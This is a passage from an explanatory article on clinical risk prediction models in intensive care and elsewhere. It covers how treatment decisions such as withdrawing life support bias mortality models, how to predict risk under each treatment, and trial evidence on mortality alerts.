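*Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* covers 8,907 intensive care patients in Singapore. Among patients whose treatment had no limits, 10.6% died in hospital, compared with 82.1% where doctors withheld some life-sustaining treatment and 91.8% where they withdrew it. About two-thirds of the deaths followed one of these decisions. These patients were presumably much sicker to begin with, so the difference in death rates doesn't show how many deaths the decisions caused. But a mortality model trained on such records would partly be predicting doctors'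 decisions to limit treatment.

The family of an intensive care patient with a 70% predicted risk of death would want to know the risk if life support continues. But the 70% is the risk under current care, in which doctors withdraw life support from some patients.

Suppose the model learned from 100 similar patients. Doctors withdrew life support from 50 of them, all of whom died, and continued it for the other 50, of whom 20 died. With 70 deaths in total, the model would predict a 70% risk of death for a similar patient. The risk with continued life support is 70% if the first 50 would all have died anyway, but only 20% if they would all have lived. The true figure is probably nearer 70% if the doctors chose well, but we can't tell from the records how near.

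Leaving out the patients whose life support was withdrawn doesn't solve the problem. In this example it would give a risk of 40%, which is too low if those patients were sicker than the rest. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients*, a study of people with strokes, tried excluding likely withdrawals, which the researchers identified using a general definition because data protection rules prevented them from checking each patient's record. Excluding those patients made little difference to the results, which is somewhat reassuring, but the paper still cites advice that models for acute brain injury are unsuitable for decisions about withdrawing life support.

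As early as 1997, an essay in the Institute of Medicine's *Approaching Death* urged caution about using predictive models to decide when to stop intensive care. Yet the review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* describes predicting prognosis after cardiac arrest or brain injury as crucial for choosing the right treatment.

Doctors' own pessimism may have a similar effect. In *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, 341 patients were given less than a 10% chance of surviving intensive care by a doctor at least once. Only 304 patients in the whole study died there, so at least 37 of the 341 survived intensive care. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, a doctor's low estimate was still associated with death. Perhaps doctors notice danger signs that the severity scores miss, or perhaps patients whose doctors have lost hope get less treatment.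 The study can't separate these explanations.

### Who might have recovered after a cardiac arrest?

When a person's heart stops, the brain loses its supply of oxygen, and many patients remain in a coma after doctors resuscitate them. Doctors use brain scans, recordings of brain activity and other tests to estimate whether these patients will recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) reports that withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death in these patients after the first 24 hours.

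Mertens and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. A transformative prophecy changes the outcome, because the patient would have recovered if treatment had continued. If the patient would have done badly anyway, the prophecy is operative and changes only how the outcome comes about. The patient dies in either case, so doctors can't tell which kind occurred.

Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, five of whom would recover if kept on life support. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, they all die and the test appears to have made no mistakes. The opposite error is easy to find, because when the test wrongly predicts recovery, doctors continue treatment and see that the patient doesn't wake.

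These hidden errors can pass from old tests to new ones. Researchers might compare an AI model's predictions with what happened to patients, but some of those patients died because an older test gave a wrong result. If the new model correctly predicted that they could recover, the researchers would count that as a mistake. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that one of the standard tests, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation, has a false positive rate of 7.7%. In a review they cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the results of the test being studied from the treating doctors.

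The obvious experiment is to continue treatment for everyone and see who wakes, but Mertens and colleagues consider this ethically very difficult because some patients would survive in a condition that they and their families wanted to avoid.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists instead. The study included 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation and were treated at one American centre. Nobody could know whether 1,431 of them would have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after less intensive treatment than they could have had.

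The team recruited 38 specialists from several countries, and three or four of them reviewed each case. Each reviewer estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 518 cases (36%), every reviewer put the chance below 1%. In 227 (16%), every reviewer put it at 1% or more, and in the other 686 (48%) the reviewers disagreed.

Elmer and colleagues report that at least one specialist saw some chance of recovery in 64% of these patients. By a stricter measure, at least one reviewer saw a 10% chance or better in only 14% of cases, and all the reviewers did in only 18 cases. Most of these patients would probably have died or never woken, but even a few percent of 1,431 patients is dozens of people.

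No one can check the estimates. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which could have made them too pessimistic, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where withdrawing treatment is common. However, they did well on a hidden test in which the team included 30 patients who had recovered. No specialist gave any of these patients a 25% or lower chance of recovery.

The timing of the decisions is also worrying. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, but half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. Some of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn that early may have had clear signs of severe brain damage, but others may have needed more time.

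### What happens when AI learns from these cases

With the specialists' judgements, researchers can examine how AI models handle patients whose outcome is unknown. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgements to compare models that predict recovery in 2,497 patients from the same centre.

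Of these patients, 1,068 had a known outcome, and 726 of them (68%) recovered. A model trained only on them would predict that most people in a coma after cardiac arrest wake up. Counting the other 1,429 patients as failures to recover lowers the recovery rate to 29%, but the model's predictions then partly reflect when doctors tend to stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead trained the model on the known outcomes while also pushing its predictions for the other patients towards the specialists' average estimate.

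The table compares three versions of their neural network. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of recovery and the actual outcome, counted as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

| How the model was trained | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists' estimates, unknown outcomes |
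|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Some weight on specialists' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on specialists' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUCs are almost identical, but families would get very different predictions from each model. The first predicts a much higher chance of recovery than the specialists did for patients whose outcomes are unknown, which could persuade families to continue treatment that has almost no chance of working. The last model's predictions are close to the specialists' on average, but only because it predicts a low chance for nearly everyone. That includes people who did recover and patients for whom every specialist saw some hope, so a doctor who relied on the model could withdraw life support from someone who would have woken.

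Shen and colleagues don't name a best model, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. But their results show that a good AUC on patients with known outcomes is very weak evidence that a model is safe to use in decisions about life support.

### Reasons to use a prediction anyway

Doctors and families have to make these decisions with or without a model, and doctors' own predictions are often wrong. Researchers at the University of Chicago asked intensive care staff every day whether each patient would survive to leave hospital. Staff had predicted at least once that 99 (23%) of the 433 survivors would die, according to PulmCCM's *It's official -- Someone's being too negative*. *Long-term functional outcome data should not in general be used* (Wilson, Hopkins and Brown, 2019) cites a study at one centre in which over half of senior intensive care doctors recalled patients who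 unexpectedly survived after the doctors had recommended limiting life support.

A good model could correct some of these errors in both directions. If a doctor expected a patient to die and the model gave an 80% chance of survival, the disagreement would be a strong reason to wait. Such a second opinion is probably the safest use of a mortality model in intensive care, because it leads to more treatment rather than less and doctors can see whether the patient recovers.

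Continuing treatment can also be cruel. It may mean months of pain and invasive procedures for a patient who will die anyway, or who will survive in a state they would have considered worse than death. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) adds that staff suffer distress and burnout when they lack clear criteria for deciding whether to continue. The paper concludes that AI could help prevent or settle some disputes between doctors and families, for example by correcting a family's unrealistic hopes or a doctor's overstated certainty.

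Some doctors doubt that another prediction would help much. May Hua, an anaesthetist at Columbia University, says in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* that intensive care scores already routinely predict an 80% to 90% risk of death. Hua says doctors usually withdraw life support because the family knows the patient would not want it or because it gradually becomes clear that there is little hope.

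### Who says that a treatment is futile?

Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it can't achieve a worthwhile goal. Prince and colleagues describe two main versions of futility. A treatment is quantitatively futile if its chance of success is too low, and qualitatively futile if success would leave the patient with too poor a quality of life. Both definitions require a judgement about what is too low or too poor, which a mortality model can't provide.

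Suppose a hospital withdraws life support whenever the risk of death with continued treatment is at least 95%. Among patients at exactly 95%, five in every 100 would have lived. Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce this to one in 100, but the hospital would also continue treating many more people who are going to die. Some patients may reasonably want to take even a 1% chance when the alternative is certain death. Others would refuse treatment with a 30% chance of success if survival meant never recognising their family again.

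One response is to include patients' wishes when assessing the model. Allyn, Ferdynus and colleagues (2016) did this for a standard intensive care score in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality*. They used decision curve analysis, which takes account of how much risk of a false result patients or their families will accept. The same score can be useful to a family that accepts a 10% risk of giving up treatment too soon, but not to one that accepts only 1%.

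Prince and colleagues answer the objection by having people decide what chance of success would justify treatment and AI help to estimate that chance. This is sensible, but it works only if the model estimates the chance that treatment would succeed. A hospital that applied a carefully debated 95% threshold to an ordinary predicted risk would still count deaths caused by earlier withdrawals of treatment as evidence that treatment fails.

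### When past neglect looks like high risk

Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for groups that received worse care. If doctors respond to its predictions by withholding effective treatment, those groups will continue to receive worse care.

Suppose two groups of patients have the same disease, and each patient's risk of death is 30% with treatment and 60% without it. Hospitals used to treat 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second.

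| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated in the past | 90% | 40% |
| Predicted risk | 33% | 48% |
| Benefit of treatment | 30 points | 30 points |

If a hospital withholds treatment from anyone with a predicted risk above 40%, nobody in the second group will get it, and the group's death rate will rise to 60%. The model was accurate for both groups, and both would have benefited equally from treatment.

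Developers could remove group membership from the model's inputs, but this often fails. Prince and colleagues note that other characteristics can act as proxies, such as an illness that is much more common in one ethnic group. They also argue that doctors' unaided decisions are prone to bias, and that a model is easier to audit than a doctor's unconscious assumptions. That is a fair point in favour of models, but comparing predictions with past outcomes would not reveal the problem in this example. An auditor would also have to ask who was treated and what would have happened to the others with treatment.

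Prince and colleagues also mention a mathematical limit to fairness. When two groups have different death rates, a model generally can't be calibrated in both and also make each kind of error equally often in both. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each patient a predicted risk of death of either 80% or 20%. In one group of 100 patients, 50 are at 80%, and in another group of 100, 20 are. Of the 50 patients in the first group who would live, 10 (20%) have the high prediction, compared with 4 of 68 (6%) in the second. If doctors withheld treatment from everyone at 80%, patients who would have lived with it would lose it more than three times as often in the first group.

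### Judging a patient by other people's deaths

A patient may also object that a group's death rate is no reason to deny treatment to an individual, because the group might differ from the patient in important ways. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an invented example with 50 men and 50 women.

| Predicted risk | Men | Women | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
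| 80% | 10 men, true rate 40% | 40 women, true rate 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 40 men, true rate 10% | 10 women, true rate 60% | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the outcome is death and a hospital withholds treatment above a predicted risk of 50%, it will turn away ten men whose true risk is 40% and treat ten women whose true risk is 60%. Adding sex to the model would correct these errors, but there could be similar ones for any characteristic the developers didn't record.

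The best reply is that all prognosis relies on what happened to other patients. A doctor who says that someone is unlikely to survive is also generalising, usually from far fewer cases and without recording which ones. If group death rates can never justify stopping treatment, then a doctor's experience can't either, and doctors would have to continue life support for almost everyone.

This reply justifies using evidence about groups, but not a fixed cutoff. A doctor may know that a patient has started to improve since the prediction, or that a patient's coma resulted from a drug overdose whose effects will wear off. Doctors therefore need the freedom to override a prediction, and patients and families need a way to challenge it.

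### Choosing who gets the last ventilator

The case for using predictions is strongest when there isn't enough treatment for everyone, because someone will go without whatever the hospital decides. But hospitals still need the right prediction.

Suppose two patients need the only available ventilator and both will die without it. With it, one has a 40% risk of death and the other an 80% risk. The ventilator lowers the first patient's risk by 60 percentage points and the second's by 20. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the first patient should get it. In this special case, ranking patients by their risk with treatment also ranks them by benefit, because they have the same risk without it.

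Many patients considered for intensive care could survive on an ordinary ward, so the benefit of a bed depends on how much it lowers a patient's risk of death. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of death in intensive care and 15% on the ward, while another has risks of 50% and 80%. The bed lowers the first patient's risk by 5 percentage points and the second's by 30, although the second patient is far more likely to die even with it. A rule that turned away high-risk patients would give the bed to the first patient, who benefits less.

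Predictions can also fail when hospitals most need them. Endo, Ohbe and colleagues (2021) found in *Conventional risk prediction models fail to accurately predict mortality risk* that established models performed poorly for people with COVID-19 in intensive care. Doctors who used those models to ration ventilators early in the pandemic would have relied on data from patients with other diseases.

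Even accurate estimates of benefit don't determine what is fair. Prince and colleagues note that rationing by cost-effectiveness can discriminate against older and disabled people. It can also penalise disadvantaged groups, whose poorer health makes them more expensive to treat. A hospital might reasonably choose a policy that is expected to save fewer lives in order to avoid making these inequalities worse. But without an explicit rule, its doctors will still ration care, in ways that patients will find much harder to see or contest.

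### Who should decide?

Doctors are best placed to estimate what a treatment can achieve, but they have no special authority on whether a small chance of survival is worth the suffering. The patient should decide that. Most intensive care patients can't speak for themselves, so their families often have to decide, but Prince and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other representatives misjudged patients' preferences between a third and half of the time. This is a good reason to ask people about their wishes before a crisis. A high predicted risk can prompt that conversation without any decision to withhold treatment.

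Decisions about scarce treatment are better made through published rules that the public has had a chance to debate. They can't be left to each patient, because one person's choice affects another's chance of survival. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the real reason is its cost. A high predicted risk from an AI model could make the real reason easier to hide, because the prediction looks like an objective medical finding.

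Laws differ on who can decide to withdraw treatment when doctors and families disagree. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas lets a doctor withdraw treatment judged futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, doctors can't withdraw life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and an independent board or the person who represents the patient makes the final decision. Critics say hospital committees merely pass the decision to more doctors. Independent review seems especially important if a model contributed to the decision, because colleagues at the same hospital are likely to share the practices that shaped the model's data.

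Prince and colleagues want AI to remain an aid, with doctors or courts responsible for the final decision. They recommend testing models on local patients and requiring them to be at least as accurate as clinicians. Accuracy is hard to check, because if doctors withdraw life support from the patients they expect to die, a model that imitates the doctors will seem very accurate.

Prince and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. Researchers can also hide a new test's results from the treating doctors, allow for errors in the older tests, and study hospitals where withdrawal is rare. Elmer and colleagues caution that even where law or custom rules out withdrawal, doctors may give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

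A hospital that uses a model needs to monitor patients' treatment and outcomes, including in groups that have received poor care in the past. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring concentrates on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, checking only the AUC wouldn't have revealed the harm. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is better, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the comparison.

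The best test, in their view, is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others and then compares their patients' outcomes. If the model is meant to spare people futile treatment, the trial would have to measure not only survival but also pain, time in hospital, survivors' quality of life and whether patients got the care they wanted.

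## How can a model be built to predict risk under each treatment?

A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know a patient's risk of death with each. Estimating these risks is called prediction under interventions. For the 74-year-old woman with a narrowed aortic valve, a model that does this would replace the single figure of 12% with two risks, one with a new valve and one without.

Predicting risk under each treatment is harder than ordinary prediction because nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If the woman has the operation, her doctors will never learn what would have happened without it. Developers have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients, whose doctors may have chosen their treatments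 for reasons that also affected their survival.

### Start with the decision

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers first specify exactly what the model will predict, which they call the prediction estimand. For the woman's operation, the estimand might look like this.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | People with a narrowed aortic valve who could reasonably have the operation or go without it |
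| Moment | The clinic visit at which doctor and patient decide |
| Treatment options | A new valve within a month, or no new valve for a year |
| Outcome and time horizon | Death from any cause within a year of the visit |
| Inputs | Only what the doctor knows at that visit |

Next, the developers choose data that contain patients like these, adjust for confounding and test the predictions.

The option of no treatment needs a duration. QRISK3 lacks one, because its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. Suppose the calculator gives a man a 9% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, 40% of similar people started a statin soon after their assessment, and statins cut the risk by a quarter. If chance decided who started one, his risk without a statin, r0, satisfies

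0.6 × r0 + 0.4 × 0.75 × r0 = 9%

This makes r0 10%. A doctor who offers statins at a risk of 10% or more would wrongly leave him out.

Developers can estimate the untreated risk from the same records by ending each person's follow-up when they start a statin and giving more weight to similar people who don't. If half of the people with very high cholesterol start a statin, each of the others counts twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes this technique for testing models and notes that it works only if enough people stay on the chosen option for the whole period.

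Follow-up also has to start when doctors choose the treatment. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis could receive a drug that has no effect. Twenty die in the first two days. On day three, doctors give the drug to half of the 80 survivors, and ten patients in each half later die. If researchers count everyone who ever got the drug as treated, 10 of 40 treated patients died (25%), compared with 30 of 60 untreated patients (50%). The drug seems to halve the death rate only because patients had to survive two days to get it.

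Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* demonstrates it by using intensive care records to study whether albumin prevents deaths from sepsis. Allowing too much time for treatment to start introduced the bias, so the main analysis counted only albumin started within 24 hours of admission.

### Models built only on treated patients

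A model can underestimate a treatment's risk for some patients if developers train it only on people who had the treatment, as EuroSCORE's developers did for heart surgery. Suppose 200 people aged 80 have identical records, but half of them are frail in ways the records don't show. Surgery would kill 20% of the frail patients and 4% of the rest. If surgeons operate only on those who aren't frail, a model trained on those operations predicts a 4% risk for all 200 people. A surgeon who relied on it would underestimate a frail patient's risk by a factor of five.

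This practice is common in research on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict ECMO patients' outcomes. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, so their data contained nothing about the risk without it, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to inform decisions about starting it. A patient whose risk of death is 60% with ECMO has a strong reason to receive it if the risk without it is 95%, but not if it is 55%.

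### Adjusting for confounding by hand

Data on both treated and untreated patients can still mislead. The invented figures below are for 200 patients, half with severe disease and half with mild.

| Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

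Treated patients died more often than untreated patients overall, but less often within both the severe and mild disease groups. Severity is a confounder because it made doctors more likely to treat and patients more likely to die.

Standardisation corrects for this by asking what would happen if all 200 patients had the treatment, and then if none did. Half of the patients are severe and half are mild, so the two standardised risks are

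With treatment: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Without treatment: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%

Treatment therefore lowers the average risk by 7.5 percentage points, whereas the crude comparison suggested that it raised the risk by 12.

Another method, inverse probability weighting, gives the same answer. Of the 100 mild patients, 20 received treatment, so each of those 20 counts as five patients, and each of the 80 treated severe patients counts as 1.25. The weighted number of deaths with treatment is 32 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 50, which is 25% of the 200 patients.

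The standardised risks are averages, but a doctor treating a patient with severe disease needs the risks for that group, which are 40% with treatment and 50% without. Real patients differ in dozens of ways and few match exactly, so developers usually fit a statistical model and use it to predict each patient's risk with and without the treatment. "Doubly robust" methods combine such a model with weighting, and can give the right average effect even if one of the two is wrong. In the albumin analysis, a doubly robust method was the most reliable. As the researchers added more of the confounders that experts had identified, the estimated effect moved towards the result of randomised trials.

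The variables that developers adjust for can differ from the model's inputs. *From algorithms to action* (Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to get surgery and more likely to die, so developers must adjust for age. A gene variant that doctors didn't know about can't have affected their choice, so it isn't a confounder. But it could still be a useful input if it helps show which treatment suits a patient.

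### What has to be true for the estimates to be right

The main assumption, called unconfoundedness, is that the data include every important common cause of treatment and death. Developers can't test this with the data they have. In the example, the records show a benefit of 10 points for severe patients, but there may be no benefit. Suppose that 55 of the 100 severe patients are frail, that the records don't include frailty, and that 60% of frail patients and 20% of the others die whether or not they are treated.

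| Severe patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 24 of 40 | 9 of 15 |
| Not frail | 8 of 40 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The totals are identical to those in the earlier table. A useless treatment looks as if it saved one severe patient in ten just because doctors treated frail patients somewhat less often (73% compared with 89%). More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

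Developers also need positivity, which means that every type of patient had some chance of receiving each option. They can check this for recorded characteristics. If doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, the data would include no outcomes for untreated severe patients. Many programs would still estimate their risk by extrapolating from mild patients.

Consistency, the assumption that was a problem for "weight loss", requires the treatment in the data to be the same as the one the doctor is considering. One patient's treatment must also not affect another patient's outcome, but it may when ventilators are scarce. Knowing how hospitals work can help developers judge whether these assumptions hold, but no statistical test can confirm them.

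A sensitivity analysis shows how much an error in the assumed treatment effect would matter. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* suggests testing a model against data generated with an effect that is, for example, 20% smaller or larger than assumed. In the statin example, changing the effect by this much would give the man an untreated risk of 9.8% or 10.2% instead of 10%. A doctor could tolerate that uncertainty, but the analysis doesn't cover other errors, such as confounding in who started a statin.

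Predicting risk under each treatment is especially difficult in intensive care. In their review *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja note that patients' conditions and treatments keep changing, that records often give only rough times for treatments, and that doctors' habits can leave few comparable patients who were treated differently. They describe their own group's study of intravenous fluids for people with sepsis and kidney injury. Patients who the model predicted would benefit from less fluid, and who received less, recovered kidney function more often. The result held in a separate group of patients, but hidden confounding could have affected both groups. The review describes such studies as hypothesis-generating.

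### Trials, health records or both?

A randomised trial removes confounding from the original choice of treatment, even by things nobody recorded. Developers can train an ordinary prediction model on the treated patients to estimate r1 and another on the untreated patients to estimate r0. But trials are often too small for detailed predictions, and they exclude many of the patients doctors see. If participants stop taking a drug, developers again have to adjust for confounding to estimate the risk with continued treatment.

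Health records cover more people and more typical care, often for longer, but developers have to assume unconfoundedness. Some methods try to avoid this assumption. For example, if similar patients get surgery more often at one hospital than another purely because of local custom, researchers can use that difference much like a natural experiment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues caution that these methods depend on other assumptions, which may not hold perfectly.

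Combining patient records with trial results is often the most practical choice. Suppose a model built on records of untreated patients predicts a 20% risk of death for someone, and trials show that a drug cuts the risk by a quarter. The predicted risk with the drug is then 15%. This works if the estimate of untreated risk is free of confounding and the drug has the same relative effect in this patient as in the trials. The second condition is hardest to defend for patients the trials excluded, such as the very old.

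### Predicting who benefits from steroids for pneumonia

One of the best recent examples, *Predicting benefit from adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids in community-acquired pneumonia* (Smit, Van Der Zee and colleagues, 2025), uses only trial data, from eight trials that included 3,224 hospital patients in total. Overall, 6.6% of patients given corticosteroids died within 30 days, compared with 8.7% of those given a placebo.

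The team trained a model on six of the trials to predict how much each patient would benefit. They started with 20 characteristics and kept only one, the level of C-reactive protein (CRP). The model predicted a benefit for patients with a CRP above 204 mg/L. The team published the model and a plan for testing it before obtaining the data from the two most recent trials.

| CRP level | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with corticosteroids |
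|---|---|---|
| 204 mg/L or less | 49 of 370 (13.2%) | 46 of 355 (13.0%) |
| Above 204 mg/L | 39 of 301 (13.0%) | 20 of 329 (6.1%) |

Without steroids, patients with high and low CRP were almost equally likely to die, so a model of untreated risk would not have shown that the two groups benefited differently from steroids. The pneumonia severity index, an established risk score, did not identify who benefited.

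The finding isn't settled. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but it weakened when the team adjusted for differences between the trials. In two further trials that had not met the entry criteria, neither group benefited. An earlier analysis that divided patients at 188 mg/L found no significant difference.

American guidelines published in 2025 recommend steroids according to how severe the pneumonia is. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) reply in *From severity-guided to C-reactive protein–guided corticosteroid treatment* that two of three recent trials in severe pneumonia found no benefit, and that the evidence for using CRP is stronger. They also want to check the CRP result in one of those trials, REMAP-CAP, which their analysis did not include. This would be valuable because the current evidence comes from only two validation trials.

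### Flexible methods can find differences that aren't there

Smit and colleagues also tried causal machine learning, which uses flexible methods such as causal forests to estimate treatment effects. These methods did better than the simple model on the six training trials but worse on the two new ones, probably because they had learned chance patterns in the training data (overfitting).

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, testing 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke with about 40,000 patients in total. One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, matches treated and untreated patients with similar predicted benefits and calculates how often the pairs with a larger predicted benefit also had a larger observed benefit. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

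In the first trial, one method based on random forests scored 0.97 for death or dependency after six months on the patients used to train it, but 0.49 on other patients from the same trial. All 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on those other patients. Simple models could still predict the outcomes well, so accurate outcome predictions did not show that the estimated benefits were right.

Aspirin may help most stroke patients by a similar, small amount, in which case there was little difference between patients for the methods to detect. But the methods still divided patients into those predicted to benefit and those predicted not to. Chen and colleagues warn that withholding aspirin from the second group could lead to worse outcomes than treating everyone.

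*Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status* (Lileikyte, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) is a more reassuring example. It used two flexible methods to look for patients who would benefit from being kept at 33°C after cardiac arrest, with data from two trials that had 2,789 patients in total. After six months, 49.4% of the cooled patients had died, compared with 47.9% of the others. One of the methods, a causal forest, gave estimates of the effect of cooling that ranged only from 1.2 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.1 points more, and a formal test found no sign that the effect really varied between patients. The 11 characteristics in the analysis gave doctors no reason to cool some patients and not others, though other characteristics could still matter.

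### How to test the finished model

In ordinary patient data, developers can check a prediction only for the treatment each patient received, and the reasons for choosing that treatment can distort the comparison. In a randomised trial, researchers can check both potential risks fairly by comparing r1 with the death rate among patients assigned to the treatment, and r0 with the rate among those assigned to go without it.

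Trial data can also show how a treatment policy would perform. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest looking at the patients whose random assignment matched the policy. For a policy of giving steroids only when CRP is above 204, these are the 329 high-CRP patients who received steroids and the 370 low-CRP patients who received a placebo. Of these 699 patients, 69 (9.9%) died, compared with 9.6% of all patients assigned to steroids and 13.1% of all those assigned to a placebo.

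The CRP policy therefore does about as well as treating everyone while giving steroids to fewer than half the patients. Treating fewer patients matters because, in the trials that recorded side effects, steroids raised the share of patients with high blood sugar from 12.8% to 24.8% and the share readmitted to hospital from 3.7% to 7.0%.

Many studies of prediction models use decision curve analysis instead. It calculates a model's net benefit at a decision threshold t:

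net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of flagged patients who had the outcome, and FP is the number of flagged patients who did not. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that t should be the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. With a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the formula gives nine false alarms the same weight as one missed death.

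Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients at this threshold, including 35 of the 50 who will die. Its net benefit is 0.035 − 0.165/9, or about 0.017. The net benefit is zero for treating no one and −0.056 for treating everyone, so using the model looks best. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* warns that the result is arbitrary if the threshold doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of the treatment.

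Even with a sensible threshold, the formula assumes that treatment does the same amount of good for every flagged patient who would otherwise have the outcome. If all 35 have advanced cancer and the treatment is a heart drug, the formula still gives a net benefit of 0.017. If some patients in the data survived because doctors treated them, the formula counts them as false alarms. Decision curve analysis is therefore better suited to diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or doesn't, than to deciding who should get a treatment that many patients in the data received.

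Missing follow-up can add another error. Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models*, found that the usual calculation understated net benefit by up to 58% in simulations where high-risk patients were more likely to drop out. In data from women with breast cancer, correcting for this changed the best strategy at some thresholds from using the model to treating everyone.

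The strongest test is still a cluster randomised trial of the whole policy, because it includes everything that happens between a prediction and a death, such as doctors ignoring the model and patients refusing treatment. The trial doesn't show whether the predicted risk under each treatment is correct, because doctors in it still choose whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that when such a trial is cheap and ethical, developers may not need a causal model, because they can test an ordinary one and see whether patients do better.

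### What reporting standards and device rules leave out

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, including, if relevant, any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a model's quality and risk of bias, with questions about the patients, inputs, outcomes and analysis. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest adding the prediction estimand to both, so that readers would know whether a predicted risk is for current care, a particular treatment or no treatment.

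Some checklists for risk models may encourage developers to ignore treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria for endorsing such models allow this. A model could meet every criterion and still harm patients when doctors use it to choose treatments.

Medical-device rules depend heavily on what the manufacturer says the product is for. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for that purpose and puts software in a higher risk class if a wrong treatment decision based on it could cause death. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review, but not software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs. A model like AIRE would therefore fall under the device rules, while one that uses only ordinary health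 records might not.

Neither system generally requires manufacturers to estimate potential risks or to run a randomised trial of a model's effect on patients. A company can sell a product as a predictor of death, show that it predicts death accurately, and leave hospitals to work out whether it should affect treatment. Before buying one, a hospital should at least ask which treatments the predicted risk assumes.

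## Do patients live longer when doctors are alerted to a high predicted risk?

Two large randomised trials found fewer deaths when hospital staff received alerts, but other trials found no difference. Most of the other encouraging results come from studies that didn't assign alerts at random, which can make an alert look more effective than it is.

### A warning from an ECG

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports the most relevant trial for mortality models. The trial took place in Taiwan and included 15,965 patients who had an ECG while under the care of 39 doctors. Patients were randomly assigned to two groups. In one, an AI model used the ECG to estimate the patient's risk of death, and the doctor received a text message within minutes if the risk was high. In the other, doctors interpreted the ECG without the model.

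The model sent a warning when a patient's risk score was higher than 95% of the scores in earlier research. Hospital patients are sicker than most people, so about 10% of them scored above this threshold.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death per 143 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups died, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. Applying the ends of that interval to the 4.3% death rate gives one fewer death per 78 patients at best and one per 2,300 at worst.

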